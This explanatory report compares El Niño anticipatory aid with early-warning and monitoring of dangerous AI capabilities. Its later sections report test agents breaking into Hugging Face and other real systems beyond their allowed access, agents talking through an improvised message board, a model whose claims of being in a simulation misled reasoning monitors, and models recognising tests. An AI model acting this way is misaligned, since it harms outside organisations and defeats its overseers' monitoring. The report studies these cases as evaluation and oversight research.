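Plans in Guatemala and El Salvador started in the same month. DG ECHO's *Central America* (2026), a bulletin from the European Commission's aid department, put the total released for the three countries at $10.5 million. Forecasts had also triggered plans in Chad and Mauritania by 2 June, according to OCHA's *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026).

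| Drought plan started by 2 June 2026 | Money set aside | People to be helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chad | $8.0m | 200,000 |
| Guatemala | $4.0m | 60,000 |
| Honduras | $4.0m | 65,000 |
| El Salvador | $2.5m | 20,000 |
| Mauritania | $2.5m | 100,000 |
| Total | $21.0m | 445,000 |

OCHA had paid out $17.4 million by then. In July, South Sudan started its first drought plan, for nearly 66,000 people. UN relief chief Tom Fletcher said in allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026) that CERF was ready to spend up to $100 million on this El Niño. By 21 October he had released more than $50 million for 11 countries, allAfrica reported.

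The Red Cross acted later and on a smaller scale. In September, Infobae's *Respuesta anticipada ante la sequía* (2026) reported that its national societies in El Salvador, Guatemala and Colombia had started drought protocols for about 22,000 people. IFRC set aside 1.2 million Swiss francs for them, to be paid in stages as the risk passed each threshold.

Delivery is harder to track than funding. In Chad, WFP and its partners gave warnings and cash to more than 170,000 people. In Honduras, WFP reports providing food, farm supplies and training to 36,000, about as many as it had planned to help. Across all its programmes, WFP warned 4.9 million people between January and September and helped more than 1.5 million before floods, storms and droughts, according to allAfrica's *At COP31, World Food Programme Urges Use of Innovative Finance* (2026). Even if everyone who received help was also warned,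 more than two-thirds of the people warned got only a message. The totals for all programmes also include disasters unrelated to El Niño.

### A correct forecast and a small plan in Honduras

The drought in Honduras arrived as forecast. The first harvest of the year failed almost completely across the Dry Corridor, a drought-prone strip of Central America, according to an article on an anti-hunger campaign site (Roberts, 2026, *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not*). By August, Honduras had declared an emergency in 75 municipalities. On 22 September, the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people.

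The March trigger was therefore a hit, but the plan covered only five municipalities and 65,000 people, about 12% of the number in the appeal. By September, 103 municipalities were on red alert. In October, La Prensa's *Sequía afecta a un millón de personas* reported an IFRC estimate that the drought was affecting a million people.

Nobody knows yet how much the early help achieved. If nearly every field failed, drought-tolerant seed may have failed too, while cash, stored grain and repaired water systems would still have been useful. The four UN agencies agreed to monitor the results together, but without a comparison group they will find it hard to say how the same families would have fared without the plan.

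PreventionWeb's *El Niño 2026* (2026) summarises a briefing on Latin America and the Caribbean, which concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of timely finance and political will, not technical capacity. The Honduran case mostly supports this. The forecast used to protect 65,000 people would have been good enough to protect many more in the same drought, although the agencies would also have needed staff, suppliers and lists of households in the other municipalities.

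A plan also helps only with the hazard named in its trigger. In June, OCHA listed $2.4 million set aside for cyclones in Fiji. By 20 November, water shortages were affecting nearly 55,000 people there, The Straits Times reported.

### Somalia again

In Somalia, the warning for late 2026 was unusually strong. allAfrica's *Somali Man Speaks Out On Mogadishu Streets About El Niño Threats* reports that FAO gave up to a 90% chance of above-normal rain in parts of the centre and south. It also describes a volunteer, Osman Yusuf Oskar, who walked through the capital with a megaphone because he thought the government was not telling people about the coming floods. His account is one man's impression, and ICRC's *As El Niño Floods Loom, Millions Could Face Further Hardship and Hunger* describes aid agencies preparing by mid-October. But if residents depend on a volunteer with a megaphone for warnings,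 the country's communication system is weak.

The money was late too. On 2 June, OCHA's $7 million plan for floods in Somalia was still "in development". Fletcher's announcement of 21 October included Somalia. He called the next two weeks critical because supplies had to be in place before the heavy rains. If delivery took at least a month, as in Mozambique, new money released that day would have reached families in late November at the earliest.

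A flood warning can give a clinic time to stock up on cholera treatment only if the clinic is still open. By 4 December, flash floods had displaced more than 15,000 people in a few weeks, according to a World Health Organization official quoted in ABC Color's *OMS* (2026). Reported cholera cases had risen by more than 60% in three weeks. Only a third of the country's 1,455 registered health centres were fully working, and more than 400 had closed during the year as funding fell.

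The floods came on top of a long drought, and 5.4 million people faced critical levels of hunger. Choularton said that WFP was reaching only 670,000 people in Somalia because it had no money to reach more. It had reached 10 million during the 2022-23 drought. The two figures may cover different periods, but no plausible difference in counting would explain so large a gap.

Donors have had a clearer forecast in 2026 than in 2022 but have provided much less funding, so poor forecasting probably doesn't explain the weak response. Lower aid budgets explain more of it, along with competing crises and higher prices for food, fuel and fertiliser.

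### Too little money to release

Anticipatory action can release only the money that donors have already provided. In June, FAO and WFP jointly appealed for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries, or about $23 a person, according to FAO's *Bracing for El Niño*. By 25 September they had received about $40 million, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *FAO alerta para falta de financiamento para enfrentar efeitos do El Niño*. An appeal depends on donors making a new decision after the warning, which is the step that failed in Somalia in 2011.

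WFP says pre-arranged funds make up less than 2% of humanitarian finance worldwide. *El Nino raises the stakes as COP31 wrestles over finance* (Jessop, 2026) found little sign at the UN climate summit in Turkey in November of the money that vulnerable countries needed.

Preparation has still improved in some ways. Anticipation Hub counts anticipatory plans in 75 countries. Kgaugelo Mkumbeni of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, writes on allAfrica (2026) that 41 African countries now report having warning systems for several hazards, up from 14 in 2015. She adds that agencies raised almost $31 million before the worst of the 2023-24 El Niño to protect over two million people in southern Africa.

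Much of the hunger from this El Niño has yet to occur. OCHA expects the effects of failed 2026 harvests to appear mainly in the first half of 2027, so cash and food delivered this winter could still reach many families before they sell their animals or run out of grain. In Malawi, 2.6 million people are likely to face acute hunger before the next harvest, and WFP is preparing to help 600,000 of them.

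## Warning of dangerous AI capabilities before they arrive

To anticipate dangerous AI capabilities, developers and governments rely on tests of existing models, trends across successive models, and experts' forecasts. All three are less direct evidence of harm than a rainfall forecast is of a failed harvest. AI also has no indicator like the temperature of the Pacific, which changes slowly and has been recorded for decades.

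### What the evidence measures

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can complete a set task. In cybersecurity, the task might be to break into a practice computer system and retrieve hidden text. To interpret such results, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. A high score therefore suggests that a model would make such attacks cheaper, but it does not show that anyone would attempt one or get past a real target's defences.

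Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break down the harm from each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Tests mainly provide evidence about the chance of success. The other terms are so uncertain that even a correct warning would be hard to confirm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With a range that wide, nobody could tell from the total whether AI had added $50 billion a year.

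Trends show how quickly test results improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Forecasting from the trend means assuming that progress will continue at the same pace.

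Experts can forecast the harm directly, for example by estimating the chance that someone will cause an epidemic with AI's help. But they have no record of similar events to learn from.

### How Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a warning stage in its safety rules. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, describes these steps:

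1. Google works out how a model could cause severe harm and defines a *critical capability level*, the minimum set of abilities the model would need. For cyberattacks, this means giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".
2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations". It reassesses later versions if they have become capable enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.
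3. Google compares the results with an *alert threshold*, set low enough to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The gap between the two is the safety buffer.
4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan.
5. The plan usually adds safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead.

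The critical levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research itself. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels, including one for models that might evade human oversight.

Google's alert threshold is less strictly defined than the drought trigger in Honduras, where a forecast below a fixed number released agreed sums to named agencies. An alert at Google starts an analysis, and staff then decide what to do. Google's framework sets no scores for the threshold, which may depend on experts' judgement as well as test results. This flexibility is useful when tests go out of date within months, but outsiders cannot tell in advance which result would lead to which action.

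### The alerts so far

| Model | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Alert not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Alert reached; Google at first could not rule out the critical level, then judged that the model had not reached it |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Alert not reached, under revised criteria |
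| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the critical level | The same, for biological information |

Google based its judgement of Gemini 3 Pro's cyber capabilities largely on two sets of challenges. In the older set, each challenge covers a single difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. The newer set has 13 challenges that simulate complete attacks with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them.

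These results are compatible because a model that often completes single steps can still fail at a long sequence, such as a ten-step attack in which a failure at any step ends the attack.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Tests of single steps therefore give an early signal, but models soon reach the maximum score. Scores on tests of complete attacks stay near zero for a long time, then rise quickly. A score of 0 out of 13 is also weak evidence of how far a model is from succeeding, since a model that could solve 20% of such challenges would still fail all 13 about one time in 18.

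Other companies' models soon did much better on the harder test. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies the test as CyScenarioBench. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, completed 29.2% of its runs, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7% in June. The same test had provided the best evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, five months before Mythos Preview's result.

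Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google's wording changed with Gemini 4 Argon. Its summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that the company could not rule out the model "approaching" the two critical levels if it had no safeguards. This was not a finding that Argon had reached either level, but Google at first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. It did the same in late October with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

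### Were the alerts false alarms?

Whether an alert was a false alarm depends on which event it was supposed to predict. Google issues an alert when a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. By that definition, the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a false alarm, because Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level in the next assessments. If the event is instead a model coming close to the critical level within 18 months, the same alert looks like a hit with a long lead time. Google gave no probability or date, so people can choose either definition after the fact.

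Google can reasonably argue that the buffer worked as designed. An alert threshold below the critical level is meant to be reached first, and Google used the time this provided to add safeguards and commission harder tests. If those steps cost little compared with the harm from a major attack, the cost-loss rule would justify many alerts that lead to nothing.

However, this defence can excuse any alert, just as an aid agency could claim to have prevented every famine that did not happen. The record is also very short. The repeated cyber alerts were one continuing warning about successive Gemini models, so there have been only two separate alerts, one for cyberattacks and one for biological and chemical weapons. Even if the critical level followed half of all alerts, two in a row would both be false alarms 25% of the time.

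The biological and chemical alert is harder to score because Google changed the criteria. In September 2025 it revised the framework to focus on the additional harm expected in the real world, calling the new version "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro then did not reach the threshold, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a test of gene-cloning problems and about the same on a virology test. The alert apparently ended because the criteria had changed, not because the newer model was weaker in biology.

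The change may still have been an improvement. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training but gave others minimal help, and sometimes made them do worse. Google also kept its safeguards as a precaution. But 11 months later it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the biological critical level, so the old criteria might have given more useful notice. To make such changes easier to judge, Google could report each new model's results under both the old and new criteria for a time, as climate scientists can with the two versions of the Niño 3.4 index.

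Anthropic has also taken precautions without establishing that a model was dangerous. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model with stronger safeguards, at the risk of a false alarm, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people seeking biological weapons.

### How the trend forecasts have fared

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the slower pace and 94 minutes at the faster one.

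AISI then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. The networks had no active defences and the model started with access to them, so the results show less about attacks on well-defended companies.

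Before those two models, AISI had found that its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model. That was good evidence that no single unusual result had distorted the trend, but it could not show whether the trend would last. The narrow spread among this autumn's El Niño forecasts was misleading in a similar way.

Epoch AI measured the size of the jump with an index that combines about 15 cyber benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview came about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). Epoch made these estimates after the models appeared, so they measure how unusual the models were, not the error of a forecast published beforehand.

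Epoch found that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software weaknesses, but was less certain about its advantage in finding them. The number of serious weaknesses that 21 organisations recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's Project Glasswing had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to look for weaknesses, so some of the increase may have come from greater spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

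### How wide the buffer needs to be

An alert threshold gives enough notice only if models cannot cross the whole buffer before the next assessment. If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates.

| Time the buffer has to cover | Growth if capability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
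|---|---|---|
| 6 months between assessments | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 9 months, including 3 to build safeguards | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 13 months, including a model that arrives 7 months early | 3.1-fold | 6.8-fold |

Suppose the critical level were a time horizon of eight hours. With assessments six months apart, the alert threshold should be about 4.8 hours at the slower pace and 3.3 hours at the faster one. Allowing for a model that arrives seven months early would lower the threshold to about 1.2 hours.

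This extra caution leads to more apparent false alarms. If progress then followed the faster trend exactly, a model would reach the 1.2-hour threshold 13 months before another reached the critical level. Two assessments would take place in between, with the critical level not yet reached at either. Google's cyber record up to Gemini 3 Pro looks much the same, so it cannot show whether the buffer was too wide or progress was slower than it might have been.

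The calculation uses time horizon as a stand-in for danger, and Epoch's seven-month figure comes from a different index. Google also has no fixed six-month testing schedule. Under its first framework, published in May 2024, Google aimed to assess models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The current version ties assessments mainly to new models and significant improvements, and allows more frequent tests or new alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

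More frequent testing reduces the buffer a developer needs. At the faster pace, capability would grow 1.6-fold between tests three months apart. But a single new model, or a new version of an existing one, can still exceed the buffer. The Mythos Preview results above came from a later version than the one AISI had first tested.

### Better tests shorten the delay

The quality of the tests also affects how long a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put danger on a single scale and assume that testers report the highest level they can demonstrate. In their model, an AI system always fails tests of abilities it lacks, so testers can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

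The key quantity is the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, which measures how likely they are to detect danger at each point on the scale. If *r* is constant and a model's true level is a distance *x* above the threshold, the chance that testers have noticed is:

1 − e^(−*rx*)

Suppose the scale counts doublings of the time horizon. The table shows the chance of detection for two values of *r* and for a set of tests with a gap just above the threshold.

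| Doublings past the threshold | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 2, with no tests for the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| One | 63% | 86% | 0% |
| Two | 86% | 98% | 86% |

With *r* = 1, a model is on average one doubling past the threshold before testers notice. One doubling takes eight months at AISI's earlier estimate and 4.7 months at its later one. Doubling the sensitivity halves the delay. However, if the tests have a gap just above the threshold, good tests elsewhere on the scale cannot make up for it until models have passed the gap.

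Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the abilities of current models with tests of more severe dangers. Google's two sets of cyber challenges do roughly this. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition between developers can leave too little money for building tests, or stop people from acting on good results.

The model is better for comparing testing strategies than for predicting a particular delay, because nobody knows the value of *r* for real tests. Its single scale also cannot represent an AI system that improves more at exploiting weaknesses than at finding them. The model doesn't include false alarms, so it cannot help decide how many are acceptable.

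### Why a test can miss an ability

Testers often get less out of a model than a determined user could, a problem called *under-elicitation*. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. A model that succeeds at a challenge 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

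AISI limits each task in its trend to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so that results are comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks and expects that more would improve performance further. The 2.5 million limit suits measuring a trend, but an alert threshold should reflect what an attacker with more money could achieve.

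Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Some tests have a hidden maximum score well below 100%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on the ExploitGym benchmark, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60-70% of its weaknesses can be exploited in the required way, so Carbon may have solved more than three-quarters of the feasible ones.

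A test can hide a jump in capability when models score near its maximum. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the top of the available benchmarks and partly because some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is weaker evidence of safety when the model can recognise the test. Comparing how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary use can help, although dangerous abilities may rarely appear in ordinary use.

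### Experts expected a biological capability years too late

Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which most experts did not expect before 2030. Tests with the non-profit SecureBio then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

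The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about when the capability would arrive, but their estimate of the risk remains untested. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would barely help to tell the two estimates apart.

The risk also did not necessarily rise fivefold when o3 passed the test, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In a randomised trial of 153 novices in mid-2025, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better at several individual tasks, however. Newer models may help more, and the trial does not show how much AI helps trained biologists. Google describes model evaluations as "often highly uncertain proxies for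 actual harm", and Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

### When the hazard is faster AI research

Developers also watch for AI that speeds up AI development, since progress could then outrun their safeguards. Google's critical level applies when AI "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past. By then the acceleration has already happened, so any lead time must come from an earlier alert. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on AI research tasks that each take people several hours, and the model was well below the alert threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research overall, though AI was starting to automate some parts of it.

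Anthropic's threshold can be met by either observed or expected acceleration. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Like acting on a drought forecast before the harvest fails, this gives more lead time, but outsiders have little means of checking the expectation.

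Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on observed progress, which others could check more easily. They would measure the past rate of progress and see whether a new model breaks the trend. As with the volcano instrument described earlier, it takes several observations to tell a real change from noise. AISI had two models far above its trends and still said it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

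### What carries over from climate forecasting

Much of the reasoning about climate warnings also applies to AI capabilities. A lower alert threshold gives more notice but more false alarms, actions that take few resources can start on weaker evidence, and developers can prepare safeguards in stages. The main difficulty is getting the data to set and check the thresholds.

Climate forecasters can compare hindcasts with measured rainfall for the same seasons. AI testers can run a new test on old models, or work out what trend they would have predicted a year ago. Both help check forecasts of capability, but there is no series of AI-enabled disasters to show which scores came before serious harm. The drought programme could roughly estimate its triggers' hit rates from eight past droughts. Nobody can estimate a hit rate for Google's alerts, because there is no confirmed case of a Gemini model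 reaching a critical level.

AI systems also change faster than the climate. The El Niño of 1997 is still a useful comparison for 2026 because the physics is the same. By November 2025, however, models could solve almost all the cyber challenges that had distinguished the Gemini 2.5 models from their successors. A model can also gain abilities after its release when somebody gives it better tools. A threshold that worked well for one generation of models may therefore be too high or too low for the next.

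Another problem is that developers largely evaluate their own models. A weather service loses no sales by forecasting a drought, but a developer that finds its model has reached a critical capability level may have to delay or restrict it. The developer also chooses the tests, sets the threshold and makes the final judgement. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use private tests, which outsiders cannot check. They add that companies define thresholds differently, so the same model can reach OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold without reaching Google's.

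*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments depended on phrases such as "as appropriate", and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company's practice could be better or worse. Outside testing helps. Google said that independent groups' results for Gemini 3 Pro agreed with its own, but Google chose the groups and made the final decision.

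Warnings would be much easier to score if developers attached a probability and a date to each one. If Google had stated in spring 2025 that a Gemini model had a 30% chance of reaching the cyber critical level within a year, that forecast would now have a Brier score. One score would be little evidence of forecasting skill, but several developers making such forecasts for each new model could build a useful record within a few years, provided that someone other than the developers judged the outcomes.

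## Detecting rare misuse and incidents in AI systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A day later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could carry out such an attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. Capability evaluations can warn that an attack is possible, but detecting one under way requires monitoring what models and their users are doing.

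In an evaluation, testers choose the task and know what they are looking for. People who look for misuse, by contrast, must search an enormous volume of ordinary use for a few users who try to stay hidden and change their behaviour when caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

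### A thousand false flags for each real one

Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful. A detector flags 99% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens to 100 million conversations if the developer adds further checks, each of which keeps 99% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are real |
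|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | about 100 million | |
| Detector | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Detector and one check | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detector and two checks | 97 | 10 | 91% |

On its own, the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false alarm rate), but it produces about 1,000 false flags for each correct one, a false alarm ratio of 99.9%. Catching every harmful conversation instead of 99% of them would barely change this, but lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the false flags to about 100 for each correct one.

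At ten minutes per conversation, staff would need almost 17,000 hours to read everything the detector flagged, but only about 180 hours to read what remained after one check. A conversation with only a 9% chance of being harmful is still worth reading, but banning every user flagged at that stage would shut out about ten innocent people for each guilty one.

Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It reports that an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents involving seven test runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false cases to read.

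### Why a second check often adds less

The 9% figure assumes that the check makes its mistakes independently of the detector. In practice, different systems often wrongly flag the same conversations. For example, a security engineer studying an attack uses much the same words as the attacker. If the check kept 20% of the detector's false flags instead of 1%, 20,000 would remain, and only 0.5% of the remaining flags would be real.

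Hugging Face ran into such shared errors while investigating the July break-in. It sent records of the attack to several commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Investigators had to switch to a model they could run on their own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

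Detectors can also miss the same cases. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if the same disguise works against both. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of its four incidents. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitors as well.

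A check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as payment records or a tip from another company. Even then, if someone uses a stolen key, both the payment records and the account history can look legitimate.

### Where warnings come from

Developers can see misuse on their own systems while it is happening. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards or investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyberattacks. The hit rate cannot be calculated from this number because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed.

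In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a suspected state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. According to The Hacker News (2025), the group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in some cases. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and described the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The detection came too late for the organisations already breached, and other companies waited about two months for the public report.

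In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign lasted a month and relied on stolen keys. In one case, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic's public report came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

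A single theft can be over in hours, even if the campaign it belongs to lasts weeks. In another case in Anthropic's report, criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attack that captured thousands of credentials in under six hours. An alert that takes a day comes too late for such a victim, but it can still protect the next one. One group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. If the attacks were evenly spread, an alert after one day could have helped more than 20 of them.

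Intelligence about attackers can give a warning before an attack. The Next Web reported that in May 2026 Google's threat analysts found a software flaw that a criminal group planned to exploit on a large scale, and told the vendor about it. As with the famine that did not happen in Somalia, nobody can say how much damage the warning prevented.

Independent researchers tend to find what a developer has missed, but sometimes long afterwards. In September 2026, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, 59 days before the July break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had already disclosed some of the 13 May activity, but the researchers thought the probing went further.

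Incident reports come too late for the first victim but can warn others. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records, and the next day it found three break-ins. Public databases are slower. The entry in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated four days after Hugging Face's own disclosure of the attack.

### How long testers took to notice

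In 2026, several organisations discovered that models they were testing had attacked real targets. The dates show how long each took to notice.

| Test and target | Activity in 2026 | Tester learned of it | Delay | Tester's public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | about 7 months | September |
| Anthropic, three other Claude models and three organisations | from April | 24 July | roughly 3 months for the earliest | 30 July |
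| Google, Gemini and three companies | May | late July | roughly 2 months | 18 September |
| OpenAI, two models and Hugging Face | 11-13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | 21 July |
| AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and open-source software | 25-28 July | 28 July | up to 3 days | 4 August |

The longest delays occurred because nobody had checked the transcripts, not because the incidents were hard to detect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company took a day to find three incidents once it looked. Anthropic did not find the January case until August because its first search, of about 141,000 runs, had left out some transcripts. The formula for detection delay given earlier assumes that somebody examines every observation as it arrives, which did not happen here.

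Anthropic could not rely on the victims to raise the alarm either. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, although in one incident Claude had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The Anthropic and Google incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, where models had internet access they were not supposed to have. The incidents are therefore not independent evidence. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed a similar case in August.

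AISI, the UK government's testing institute, deliberately gave its models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and that staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that monitoring designed for the test could have detected the behaviour sooner.

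### The signals before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the authorities, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test systems, and the next day it connected them to the intrusion. By then, its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

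OpenAI had received earlier signals. The technical report by OpenAI describes three:

- Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The activity continued.
- On 27 June, 14 days before, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.
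- On 5 July, six days before, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI therefore had weeks of lead time, and on two of these occasions it investigated the alert. As in Valencia, the failure came between the warning and the decision. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another.

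A rule set in advance, such as stopping all cyber tests whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, would have applied in May. How much such a rule would disrupt testing depends on how many similar alerts were false alarms, which readers can't judge from an account of one break-in. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that simultaneous tests produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up.

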